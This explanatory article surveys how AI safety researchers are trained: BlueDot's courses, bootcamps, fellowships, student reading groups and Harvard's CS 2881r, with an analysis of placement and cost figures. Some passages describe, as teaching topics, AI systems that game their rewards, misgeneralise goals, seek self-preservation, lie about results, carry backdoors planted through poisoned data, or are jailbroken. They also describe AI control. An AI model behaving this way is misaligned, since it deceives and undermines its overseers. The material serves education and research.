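# Courses, explainers and conferences that train AI safety researchers

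## How people enter AI safety research

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. People in the field disagree about which harms matter most. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition of groups with different concerns. Some researchers focus mainly on whether AI models do what they are supposed to do, while others fear systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown. A third group considers that fear a distraction from biased models, exploited workers and the power of a few companies.

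Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because tests can reveal failures, as Singh (2026) notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, but cannot show that no serious failure remains. Nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced system will behave in a situation its makers never tried. Most of the technical work is experimental. The guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, from May 2026, estimates that over 80% of full-time researchers run hands-on experiments with language models, and that the rest do essentially mathematical work.

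Field-building is work meant to increase the number and ability of people in a field, rather than to do the field's research. In AI safety, it includes online courses, bootcamps, introductory videos, conferences and research fellowships, most of which started after the field did.

Established academic disciplines get new researchers from their own degrees, but AI safety had no such supply. Early researchers worked at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that dates from 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research institute that opened at Oxford in 2005. As late as 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When large language models made the subject experimental, the field needed people who could program and run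 experiments. It had to recruit them from elsewhere, and they arrived with only some of the skills they needed. The *Roadmap* describes two typical cases: the physicist or mathematician who knows how to do research but has written little code, and the software engineer who codes well but has never done research. No ordinary degree fills those gaps in a few months, so people in the field wrote their own courses. Students started some of them. MATS, now the best-known research fellowship, began as a part-time project at Stanford.

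### A newcomer's route

Videos, podcasts and online essays are often a person's first contact with AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours, which produces some of them. For example, a programmer at a bank might watch a video about how a company could lose control of its own AI models. The video only has to make her aware that the problem exists and that people are paid to work on it.

She then applies for a cohort course, in which a small group reads set texts and meets to discuss them with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, offers a five-day course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) and a six-day course on technical safety. Ruth should finish knowing the main arguments and lines of research, and having met a few people at her own stage. She also gets a certificate. It is a weak signal because getting in is easy,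 but according to the *Roadmap* it still raises her chances at the next application.

Ruth knows the arguments, but to learn to run experiments she needs a bootcamp, a full-time course built around exercises. ML4Good lasts seven days and suits beginners. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is harder. It runs for four to five weeks in London, with programming exercises on deep learning, the transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists ARENA's travel, accommodation and meals as fully covered. Applicants need Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. If ARENA turns Ruth down, she can work through the same exercises at home, because the curriculum is public. This is worth doing because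 many fellowship mentors assume that their fellows know the material.

A conference should also give Ruth contacts. She meets people who supervise research, learns which questions they currently care about, and may hear of an opening before anyone advertises it. Even a short meeting can matter. In one history collected by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a student got talking to someone at a retreat in 2022 who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a bootcamp and three weeks to learn the material. The bootcamp led to an internship and eventually to a post at Coefficient Giving. Like many people, he didn't take the steps in Ruth's order.

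The next step is a research fellowship, in which people do research under a mentor for some weeks or months. Ruth would probably start with an unpaid, part-time one that she can do in the evenings. SPAR, the largest of these, accepts about 20% of people who apply to several of its projects. Full-time fellowships are more selective. MATS, which runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, accepts about 5% of applicants. According to Larkin's list, it pays $1,250 a week, provides another $2,000 a week for computing, and helps with housing. The AI company Anthropic chose 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. The *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to such a programme already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference or something equivalent.

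Applying for fellowships takes a lot of work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's account, records 22 hours spent on MATS alone, without an offer: four on the general form, thirteen on questions for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Accepting a fellowship can also mean giving up income. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon worth nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at a third of the pay.

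Ruth should aim to leave a fellowship with a finished piece of research, which counts for more with employers than the fellowship's name on her CV. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says safety organisations want people who already know the field and can do good work without much direction. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she urged listeners late in 2026 to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, but warned that many people drop out once they see how much work a career change takes. She also cited a calculation in which the switch takes three months. The *Roadmap* gives several months as the optimistic case and a year or more as the median. On the median estimate, someone who believes, as Rodriguez does, that there may be only a year left to make a difference would complete the switch just as that year ran out.

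### How large the field is, and who pays

According to the most detailed headcount, from September 2025, there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total of 1,100 was up from an estimated 400 in 2022, with technical work doubling and non-technical work growing fivefold.

These numbers are rough. They come from listing organisations that work on AI safety and estimating the staff of each from its website, so they may leave out university researchers who work on safety problems in ordinary computer science departments. A member of one Berkeley centre objected that the list gave it 10 technical staff, when he would have said 18. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought its count was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

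Published papers suggest that the undercount is large. A language model classified every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, using titles and abstracts. It labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as AI safety in 2019 and 999 of 11,979 in 2026, before the third conference of that year had taken place. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. That share is a lower bound, because the search could miss a credit deep in an appendix, but many people now probably do safety research without having taken a route like Ruth's.

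Research training has grown faster than the number of jobs. More than twenty research fellowships have started in the past few years. In its April 2026 post *AI safety’s biggest talent gap isn’t researchers*, Kairos, which runs several training programmes, expects these fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows that year, about twice the whole headcount of a few months earlier. Some fellows will be counted more than once, since people often do two or three fellowships in a row. Even so, the organisations on the list seem unlikely to be able to employ most of them.

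Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds training, events and student groups and says it gave away over $150 million in 2025. That is more than $130,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the headcount, although the team also funds some work outside AI. Its eleven staff make up a third of the grant-maker's capacity for AI, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Other programmes have also raised large amounts, such as the $50 million Kairos announced in 2026. Several organisations that publish evidence for field-building are partly funded by the Coefficient Giving team, whose judgement that evidence supports. Rodriguez openly says that this is true of her own employer.

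### The argument for recruiting

The multiplier argument is the usual justification for spending so much on training people instead of on research. If a researcher takes a short time away from her own research and persuades an equally able friend to enter the field for the rest of his career, she nearly doubles what she would have contributed alone.

The argument needs two premises. One concerns how good her own research would have been. The other concerns how easily she can persuade able people to change course. A little algebra shows how they work together. Let $D$ be the value of the research she gives up, $R$ the value of the recruit's whole career in the field, and $p$ the amount by which her efforts raised the probability of his entering it. Recruiting is the better use of her time when

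$$pR > D.$$

Suppose she gives up one year, and the friend is as good a researcher as she is and has forty working years ahead. Then $p$ only has to exceed one in forty, and the case for recruiting looks overwhelming. The case is weaker if she is a much better researcher than the friend, because $D$ is larger, or if time is short. If human research will matter for only three more years and the recruit spends one of them retraining, $R$ falls to two years' work and $p$ must exceed one half. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have less reason to rely on the multiplier than people who expect it late, unless they can recruit many people at once or find people who need almost no training.

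There is almost no evidence for the first premise. A member of Coefficient Giving's team who argues for this work concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare it with research, and offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions instead. For the second premise, she relies on career histories and on surveys of people who are mostly already in the field and tend to remember what brought them there.

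According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If its courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot, with a staff of seven, would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and nothing in the calculation favours it over 1%, which would give about ten careers. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with a headcount of 1,100 for the whole field, because it would mean that almost everybody in AI safety had taken a BlueDot course. The two figures must use different definitions of a job in AI safety.

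The algebra also leaves out whether the field has room for the recruit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of what people in the field had written about hiring, finds a good supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones to supervise them. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. If Ruth gets a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, her recruiter has added very little. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best. That may well be true of the posts that are hardest to fill, but it is a weaker reason to train another thousand beginners.

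Recruitment can also do harm, by drawing people away from something more useful or by giving able people a poor introduction that puts them off. Some critics think the field has so far made matters worse, for instance by advertising how valuable AI could be. 80,000 Hours thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but grants that the people who walked away are hard to survey.

### Judging a programme

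Programmes most like to publish their placement rate, the share of participants who later work in the field. MATS reports a rate of about 80%. BlueDot's would be about 14% if all 7,000 of its people count as participants. This difference isn't enough to conclude that MATS teaches six times as well.

Most of the gap could be a selection effect, caused by whom a programme admitted rather than what it did for them. If a fellowship takes one applicant in twenty, and many of those it admits have published papers, most of its fellows would probably find research jobs even if it taught them nothing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that when fellowships admit people less committed to the cause, fewer may stay in the field afterwards, but the programme has more chance of changing what they do.

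That change is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If Ruth would have found the same job a year later by studying alone, her bootcamp added one year of work, no matter how highly she recommends it. An evaluator cannot observe what she would have done without the bootcamp, so they have to estimate it from similar people who did not attend.

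A placement rate also does not measure whether participants understood what they were taught. Participants with a shallow understanding can repeat the field's terms and conclusions but cannot derive, test or apply them. For example, a participant might be able to explain that a model trained on human approval may learn to flatter people, but be unable to design an experiment to distinguish a flattering model from an honest one.

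## The AI Safety Fundamentals course and its student reading groups

AI Safety Fundamentals is a cohort course that teaches newcomers the main arguments and lines of research in AI safety. It started in Cambridge, England, in 2021, when most of this material existed only as scattered papers and blog posts. BlueDot Impact now runs its successors, and student groups at several universities teach their own versions.

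### From a local reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 Cambridge had one regular AI safety activity, a discussion group that read a paper or blog post for each meeting. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and soon stopped coming, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same basic concepts. The usual advice to people learning alone was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. But beginners could not tell the important posts from half-finished ideas, and researchers did not have time to teach the basics to everyone who asked.

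Dewi Erwan worked at EA Cambridge, a local group within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources. In November 2020 he discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum. They tested it from January to March 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. Ngo facilitated one cohort of five, and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, the other. The participants could then teach the course to their own groups.

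That summer the organisers opened the course to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. He accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators. About 120 participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions. On the feedback form, participants reported that the course had made them, on average, 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. This is weak evidence, because half the participants did not fill in the form, and those who did had to recall how likely they had thought it at the start.

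Some people in the field doubted that the course was a good idea, because they thought anyone serious could find the material alone, as earlier researchers had. The organisers replied that even very able people waste a lot of time putting together their own curriculum. That is probably true, but it means that for the most determined newcomers, who would have entered the field anyway, the course mainly saves time. Other critics had the familiar worry that the course would advertise artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers looked for applicants who wanted to work on safety, and thought the worry mattered much less once ChatGPT had made the subject famous.

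Erwan and his colleague Jamie Bernardi ran a larger round in early 2022 and founded BlueDot Impact the same year. BlueDot Impact said in its launch announcement that its purpose was to increase the number of people who work on the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way".

### One week of the course

Ngo published the late-2022 version of the syllabus, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, for anyone to use. It has an optional introduction to machine learning, seven weeks of reading and discussion, and a final project. Week 2 is about how an AI system could end up with goals that its makers did not intend. If Ruth, the bank programmer, takes the course, she should set aside two hours to prepare for that week, with about 90 minutes for the four core readings and half an hour for one exercise.

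The readings distinguish two ways in which training can go wrong. Suppose engineers train a robot in simulated mazes and want it to find the exit. If they give it points for each new square it enters, it may wander around collecting points and ignore the exit. The engineers have rewarded the wrong thing, a problem known as reward misspecification or outer misalignment. Suppose they then reward the robot only for reaching the exit, but the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze. The robot may learn to go to the top right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment. The reward was correct, but the robot learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and nobody will notice until the robot is tested in a maze with the exit somewhere else.

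This can happen because the reward changes the robot's behaviour only during training, and the robot does not look it up when deciding where to go. Ngo makes this point in his notes and compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring about other things that used to help with that.

Ruth then reads a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a very capable system would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources because both help with almost any final goal. This is called instrumental convergence. The last reading, a paper by Ngo, describes how all of these problems might arise in systems trained with deep learning.

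For her exercise, Ruth can explain why the misbehaving agents in the reading on reward misspecification are not examples of goal misgeneralisation, and then design a small experiment that would produce goal misgeneralisation. For the explanation, she has to work out how the designers' reward function would score the bad behaviour. The robot that wanders around collecting points gets a high score, so the reward is at fault, whereas the robot that goes to the wrong corner gets nothing. Her experiment could train one robot with the exit always in the same corner and another with the exit in random places, then test both on new mazes. If only the first robot fails, she can be fairly confident that it failed because it learned the wrong goal, not because the new mazes were too hard.

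The exercise makes her apply the distinction instead of just recognising it. But in the summer 2021 round, most participants skipped the exercises or found them of little use, partly because facilitators did not bring them up in discussions. Participants were often still confused about inner and outer alignment, among other ideas, when the course ended.

Ruth then meets her group of four to six people for an hour and a half. The organisers have matched them by how much they know about machine learning and safety. A facilitator can ask Ngo's open questions, such as whether it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning, or whether an AI system that cares only about the near future would still seek power. In 2022 the facilitators had little else to work with.

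BlueDot Impact later planned the meetings much more tightly. Its *Template Session Plan* for March 2024 gives the session on this topic 110 minutes. Participants write down their questions in silence and then discuss them. They vote by gut response on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", then pair up to work out why they voted differently. After a break, they teach each other about cases of misalignment that they researched before the meeting. One partner explains a case for seven minutes without notes. The other should then be able to say from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and which type of misalignment this was and why. They swap roles, and afterwards some explain their partner's case to the whole group.

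A participant with only a vague idea of the terms will find this session hard, but she can get through it by repeating her partner's classification, including any mistakes. To check whether she understands the distinction, the facilitator would need to give her a case that nobody has classified for her.

After the last week of reading, participants in Ngo's version had four weeks for a project of at least ten hours, which they presented informally to their group. A complete beginner could train a neural network on a standard dataset. Other participants could write a critique of one of the readings, or look for prompts on which a language model fails to do something it is capable of doing. Ngo wanted the project to be a first step towards contributing to the field. Many participants in the 2021 round had wanted more time for their projects or more help from somebody who knew the area.

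### What happened to the 2022 participants

About 450 people applied for the 2022 course, and the organisers offered places to 342 of them. BlueDot later compared how many of the 342 worked on AI safety before the course and about two years after it.

For the starting figure, BlueDot used the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. It judged that 18 people were already working in the field. For the later figure, it surveyed alumni in January 2024 and searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It counted 123 of 342 people as working on AI safety more or less full time, which is 36%, although BlueDot published 37%.

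Twenty of the 105 additional careers belong to people who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they either planned to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot compared their applications with their survey answers and what they did afterwards, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 people already wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to get there, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find useful jobs sooner and do those jobs better.

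The count of 123 is probably roughly right, since people tend to put their jobs on LinkedIn. It may be a little high, because BlueDot's staff decided what counted as AI safety work and had a reason to count generously. It may also include people who hardly took part, because BlueDot counts everyone who received an offer, and in 2022 it did not know who had come to the meetings or done the reading.

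The figure of 20 is much less certain. People who apply for an eight-week course on AI safety have some interest in the subject, whatever they write about their careers. Some of the 20 had no career plans, so they might well have chosen AI safety later. ChatGPT also came out between the course and the survey and drew many people's attention to AI. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants it rejected in the same way. The comparison would be imperfect, because the organisers presumably turned down weaker candidates. But if a fifth of the rejected applicants had also found jobs in the field, it would be hard to credit the course with most of the rise.

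### What each career cost

BlueDot puts the cost of the 2022 course at £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. Dividing that by all 105 additional people gives £1,430 each, which is right only if none of them would have entered the field otherwise. Counting only the 20 gives £7,500 each. BlueDot's claim is about "most" of the 20, which could mean as few as 11, and the cost would then be nearly £14,000 each.

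BlueDot did not publish a breakdown of the £440 per student, but it probably includes pay for both facilitators and staff. Ngo's announcement of the 2022 round, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), offered facilitators $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks. With about five students in each group, this would come to roughly £150 per student, or a third of the £440. The organisers also spent about four months of staff time on applications and logistics, which the remaining £100,000 or so would more than cover.

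The £440 almost certainly leaves out the students' own time. Seven weeks of preparation and meetings plus the project take about 35 hours, so 342 students who completed everything would have spent about 12,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. The figure also leaves out any later training. An alumnus who went on to a paid fellowship such as MATS cost the field far more than £1,430.

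The 85 people who already had plans could matter as much as the 20. If the course brought each of them into the field three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work, at a cost of around £7,000 per year of work. Nobody measured how much earlier they started. But the course was cheap enough to be good value even if BlueDot has overestimated its effect several times over. It would be poor value only if it changed almost nobody's career, which is still possible given the 2022 figures.

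### How BlueDot changed the course

After 2022 BlueDot started to record who took part. Participants tick off and rate each reading on the course website, and logging in to a meeting records their attendance. BlueDot breaks up groups that have become too small and moves the remaining members, so that people do not end up in a nearly empty call. These changes can be annoying. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that some participants had to change their regular meeting time, and that BlueDot dissolved one group with little warning to its facilitator.

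Finding facilitators had also been difficult. In 2022 the organisers sent last-minute messages to people they knew. By 2024 they had hired teaching fellows, who worked half time or more and led five to ten groups each. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot accepted them. Automation cut the work of running a course from three months of one person's full-time work to about a fifth of a full-time job.

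These changes did not stop people from dropping out. In the course that began in June 2024, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, compared with 71% in the March course. Jones thinks an extra week of material may explain the drop. However, the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June. BlueDot had started keeping people in the same group for the project phase, and it gave them templates, examples of good projects and weekly goals.

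BlueDot also rated 56% of the June projects as high quality, up from 42% in March. The share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. Some of the improvement may come from a change of judges. BlueDot formally recruited judges for the first time for the June course, having previously relied on its own staff, facilitators and contacts. The rise in submissions is better evidence that the extra support worked, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement.

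Most of the participants Jones and his colleagues interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, and he thinks the course taught this kind of knowledge very well. He rates it as only "okay" at developing skills. Most participants went from poor to okay at telling good research ideas from bad ones. Participants also often failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, which was one of the main things BlueDot wanted to teach them.

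By then, BlueDot was paying for advertisements to recruit students. Jones puts the cost per accepted applicant at £228 on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter. Reddit advertisements cost more than £1,500 per application and produced no accepted applicants. The LinkedIn figure is half what the organisers had spent per student on the whole course in 2022.

BlueDot Impact's main technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and now takes 30 hours, either over six weeks at five hours a week or in six days at five hours a day. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for two hours. The six-day version suits people who can take a week off but cannot commit to an evening every week for six weeks. But it leaves little time to think about the material. Participants in 2021 advised later participants to read the texts a few days before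 each discussion, which is impossible when there is a new unit every day.

BlueDot has also become stricter about preparation. Chris Strahle, a facilitator whose guide BlueDot Impact published in August 2026, used to let people who had not done the reading sit in. He found that this disrupted the meeting and that the same people often came unprepared the next time. He now asks them to reschedule. He also has participants divide up the topics for each exercise in advance, so they have something to explain to one another.

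The project is no longer part of the main course. Participants can apply afterwards for a separate sprint, which BlueDot Impact describes as 30 hours of work with weekly mentoring from an expert. The sprint requires coding experience, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* gives priority to people who have taken the course and offers grants for computing. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists recent projects, including an attempt to reproduce a study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and an article that encourages participants to have AI write their code. The sprint addresses the main complaints about the old project, which were that it was too short and came with too little help, but people can now finish the main course without trying any research.

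Graduates get more career help than they did in 2022. BlueDot looks for promising participants during the course, introduces them to employers and fellowship organisers, and gives grants to people who want to change careers or start a project. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it has awarded $12.6 million in grants and raised $71 million, and its staff of 20 should grow to 50 within a year. It has moved its headquarters to San Francisco. These sums cover all of its work, including courses on AI governance and biosecurity, but they are far larger than the £150,000 the 2022 course cost.

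BlueDot says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, a much smaller share than in the 2022 cohort. Many of the 10,000 took a course too recently to have changed jobs, and some studied biosecurity. The people who applied in early 2022, before most of the public had heard of AI safety, were also probably unusually committed. Their placement rate is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of someone taking the course now.

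### What a newcomer learns first

Ngo's syllabus began with what AGI is and why anyone should expect it. Newcomers first did 75 minutes of reading on general arguments about intelligence, the history of AI research and a forecast of when computers might be powerful enough to match the human brain. Week 2 covered misaligned goals, and Week 3 covered how AI systems with such goals might cause a catastrophe.

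The technical course now starts with problems that have already occurred. Its first unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, has a core reading on recent AI models that exploit flaws in their reward, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Other readings introduce alignment and discuss the dangers of many AI systems interacting. "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", which Ngo had listed as more accessible further reading, is now part of the core. "What failure looks like", an essay on how AI could lead to catastrophe, used to be required but is now optional.

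The change reflects better evidence. In 2022 a course had to rely on small experiments and thought experiments, but a newcomer can now read about the same problems in commercial models. BlueDot Impact's outline of the 2026 course shows that the rest of the syllabus has also moved towards methods that AI companies use on current systems.

| Topic | Late 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What AGI is and when it might arrive | Why it is hard to build AI safely |
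| Training with human feedback | Week 4 | Unit 2 |
| Helping people supervise tasks too hard for them to check | Week 5 | One of several topics in Unit 2 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | No week of its own | Unit 3 |
| Interpretability | Week 6 | Unit 4 |
| Limiting the damage if a model is unsafe | No week of its own | Unit 5 |
| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how AI systems reason and act in the world | Part of Week 7 | No unit |
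| AI governance | Part of Week 7 | A separate course |
| Project | Four weeks at the end | A separate 30-hour sprint |

The 2026 course is more practical, and participants can choose to study how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models. In the last unit, they write a one-page plan for their future work and look at jobs and fellowships to apply for.

The course has cut or shortened some of its harder theory. Agent foundations had its own unit in 2023, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, but BlueDot dropped it from later versions. Week 5 of the old course had 110 minutes of core reading on how people could supervise AI systems that are better than they are. One proposal was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them, and participants tried it as a game. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* has a text on scaling human feedback, one of three that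 together should take 25 minutes. Participants in 2021 named debate as one of the ideas they found most confusing, so participants may be glad to spend less time on it. But one of the old readings was about what is wrong with a proposal like this, and 25 minutes is not enough to learn that.

BlueDot has not always predicted which topics would last. In 2024 it considered dropping AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, because later parts of the course did not build on it. AI control is now one of the main techniques the course covers.

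BlueDot now teaches the general case for worrying about AGI in a separate course on AGI strategy, which it strongly recommends but does not require before the technical course. Someone who skips it may learn a lot about testing AI models without ever working through the argument that those models could cause a catastrophe. Participants were already failing to grasp that argument in 2024.

### Student reading groups

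From the start, the organisers in Cambridge wanted other groups to use their course, and they offered guides and individual advice to anyone who wanted to run it. A student group needs only the public syllabus, a room and someone who knows enough to lead the discussion. Walker's *AI Safety Fundamentals* contains his notes on the texts he read each week with a group at Imperial College London. Other groups changed the syllabus. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, for example, adapts the Cambridge version and makes the exercises optional.

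The biggest change many groups make is to have people read during the meeting. Students have coursework and exams, and are likely to stop coming to a voluntary group if they feel guilty about not doing the reading. In its advice to local groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) pointed organisers to a version of the course that fits all the reading into one two-hour session a week.

MIT's AI safety student group, MAIA, works in a similar way. In summer 2026, its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) was an eight-week reading group that met once a week in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants. MAIA assigned no work outside the meetings. Participants could first learn the basics of machine learning at their own pace. The meetings started with trends in AI and forecasts of when AGI might arrive. The next two weeks were about outer and inner alignment, which Ngo had covered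 in a single week. Later meetings covered threats such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioterrorism, methods for controlling and supervising AI, interpretability and testing, and law and policy. The last week was about research and careers.

MAIA's syllabus is closer to Ngo's than BlueDot's is, since it still starts with where AI is heading. It is also up to date. MAIA revised its spring syllabus for the summer and added evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A few students can make such a change between terms, whereas a university department might need a year.

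The disadvantage is that participants have much less time. If each meeting lasts two hours, eight weeks come to 16 hours including the reading, about half of what BlueDot's technical course takes. Another group's plan for its first meeting, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, gives ten minutes to reading and discussing what AI will do to the world and why people are building it, and five to what AGI is. Students can learn in that time that there is a serious question, but not much about the arguments on either side.

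BlueDot and the student groups both find that many people will not prepare for a voluntary course. BlueDot asks these people to come back when they have done the reading. It can do this because it runs many groups and can offer them another session. A student group with eight members would soon have nobody left if it did the same. Reading in the meeting at least ensures that everyone has seen the text before they discuss it, but slow readers have to rush and nobody has a few days to notice what they did not understand. This format suits students who are still deciding whether they are interested. Those who already know they want to do research would probably learn more from BlueDot's longer course, or from working through Ngo's exercises with a friend.

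## University courses taught for credit

University teachers can give poor grades to students who do not prepare, whereas BlueDot and the student groups can do little about them. In winter 2024 the University of Toronto offered a graduate course on alignment. Its teacher believed that it was the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, and that all but one of the others had started in the previous six months. Since then Harvard, Princeton, Oxford, Tübingen and the University of Massachusetts, among others, have taught AI safety or alignment for credit.

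### Harvard's CS 2881r

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard who also works part time at OpenAI. He first taught CS 2881r, a graduate course on AI safety, in autumn 2025. He asked students to have experience with proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning, and to be able to train a simple neural network in Python (Barak, 2025, *CS 2881R*).

Applicants also had to complete an assignment the summer before the course. Barak told them in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. He offered each applicant up to $40 for computing. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in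 the interest form. The staff admitted about 70 students based on their assignment, interest and background. Half were experienced undergraduates, and perhaps seven were doing PhDs.

The class met on Thursdays for nearly three hours. Before each meeting, students read papers on Perusall, a website where they could comment on the text and answer one another. Barak read the comments to see what students found confusing. He assigned five papers for the second lecture, on how companies train language models. He also wanted students to ask whether every safety problem and every proposed solution would get better or worse as AI systems grew.

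At most lectures a group of about four students spent 15 minutes presenting an experiment they had run on that week's topic. For the second week, Barak suggested finding out whether a language model does better on standard tests when the prompt begins by telling it that it is a particular famous person. The students would take 10,000 names and give each name $i$ a number $P_i$. They would then pick names at random, with the probability of each name given by

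$$p_i = \frac{e^{P_i}}{\sum_j e^{P_j}}.$$

Suppose they pick name $i$, put "You are" and the name in front of a question, and give the model's answer a score $r$. In the usual form of the method, they compare $r$ with the average score so far, $b$, and change every number $P_k$ by

$$\Delta P_k = \eta\,(r-b)\,(\mathbf{1}[k=i]-p_k).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ is 1 for the name they picked and 0 for the others. If the answer was better than average, that name becomes more likely and the others slightly less likely. This is a policy-gradient method, and companies use methods from the same family to train language models on rewards. The students have only 10,000 numbers to adjust instead of billions, so they can see what each step does. They can also see how slow the method is. Every name starts with a chance of one in 10,000, so if the probabilities hardly move,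 more than a third of the names will not have come up after 10,000 answers.

Other experiments were more directly about safety. For the third week, Barak suggested that one team collect prompts that get a model to break its rules, and that another test whether the model resisted them better when it reasoned for longer. For the lecture on deception, he suggested giving models impossible tasks to see whether they would lie about the results. He had worried that groups would not be able to produce anything in the time available, but they did. He also liked having them present failed experiments, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product.

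These presentations were voluntary and earned no marks. The grade depended mainly on two projects. For the first, students reproduced a result from one of five papers and changed something, such as the model or the prompt wording. For the second, most students worked in groups of two to four, and each group wrote a five-to-ten-page paper and made a poster. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 of computing costs per final project, although most groups spent much less.

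Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes several tests of recent claims. Anthropic had reported that its models could sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers had inserted into the models' internal activity. One group reproduced this result with a much smaller model, but the model named the concept only 20% of the time, and its success depended heavily on the prompt. It was better at judging how strongly the students had inserted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy.

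Another project studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it sees a particular trigger. The students trained 175 copies of a model on data with different proportions of poisoned examples. They estimated that the backdoor would work half the time once 3.6% of the examples were poisoned. Near that level, the same data produced a backdoor in some copies but not others, so a student who had trained only one copy could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Students can remember this risk more easily after seeing it in their own experiment.

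Rinberg thinks universities should do more of this. Many AI safety papers report that the researchers tried something and it worked, and students can find out when it stops working. Such projects are also easier to mark. A teaching assistant can quickly compare a student's graph with the one in the original paper, and the required change makes it harder to get full marks by running the published code. But Rinberg thinks AI tools may eventually make that change too easy as well. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. A good project therefore shows what a group can do with AI more than what each member understands.

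### Barak's doubts and his students' answers

Barak wrote the post *Learnings from AI safety course so far* in late September, after four of the 13 lectures. In it, he worried that students were not learning enough when lectures became too philosophical. The experiments were technical, but only one group presented each week, and he found it hard to set weekly homework for such a varied course.

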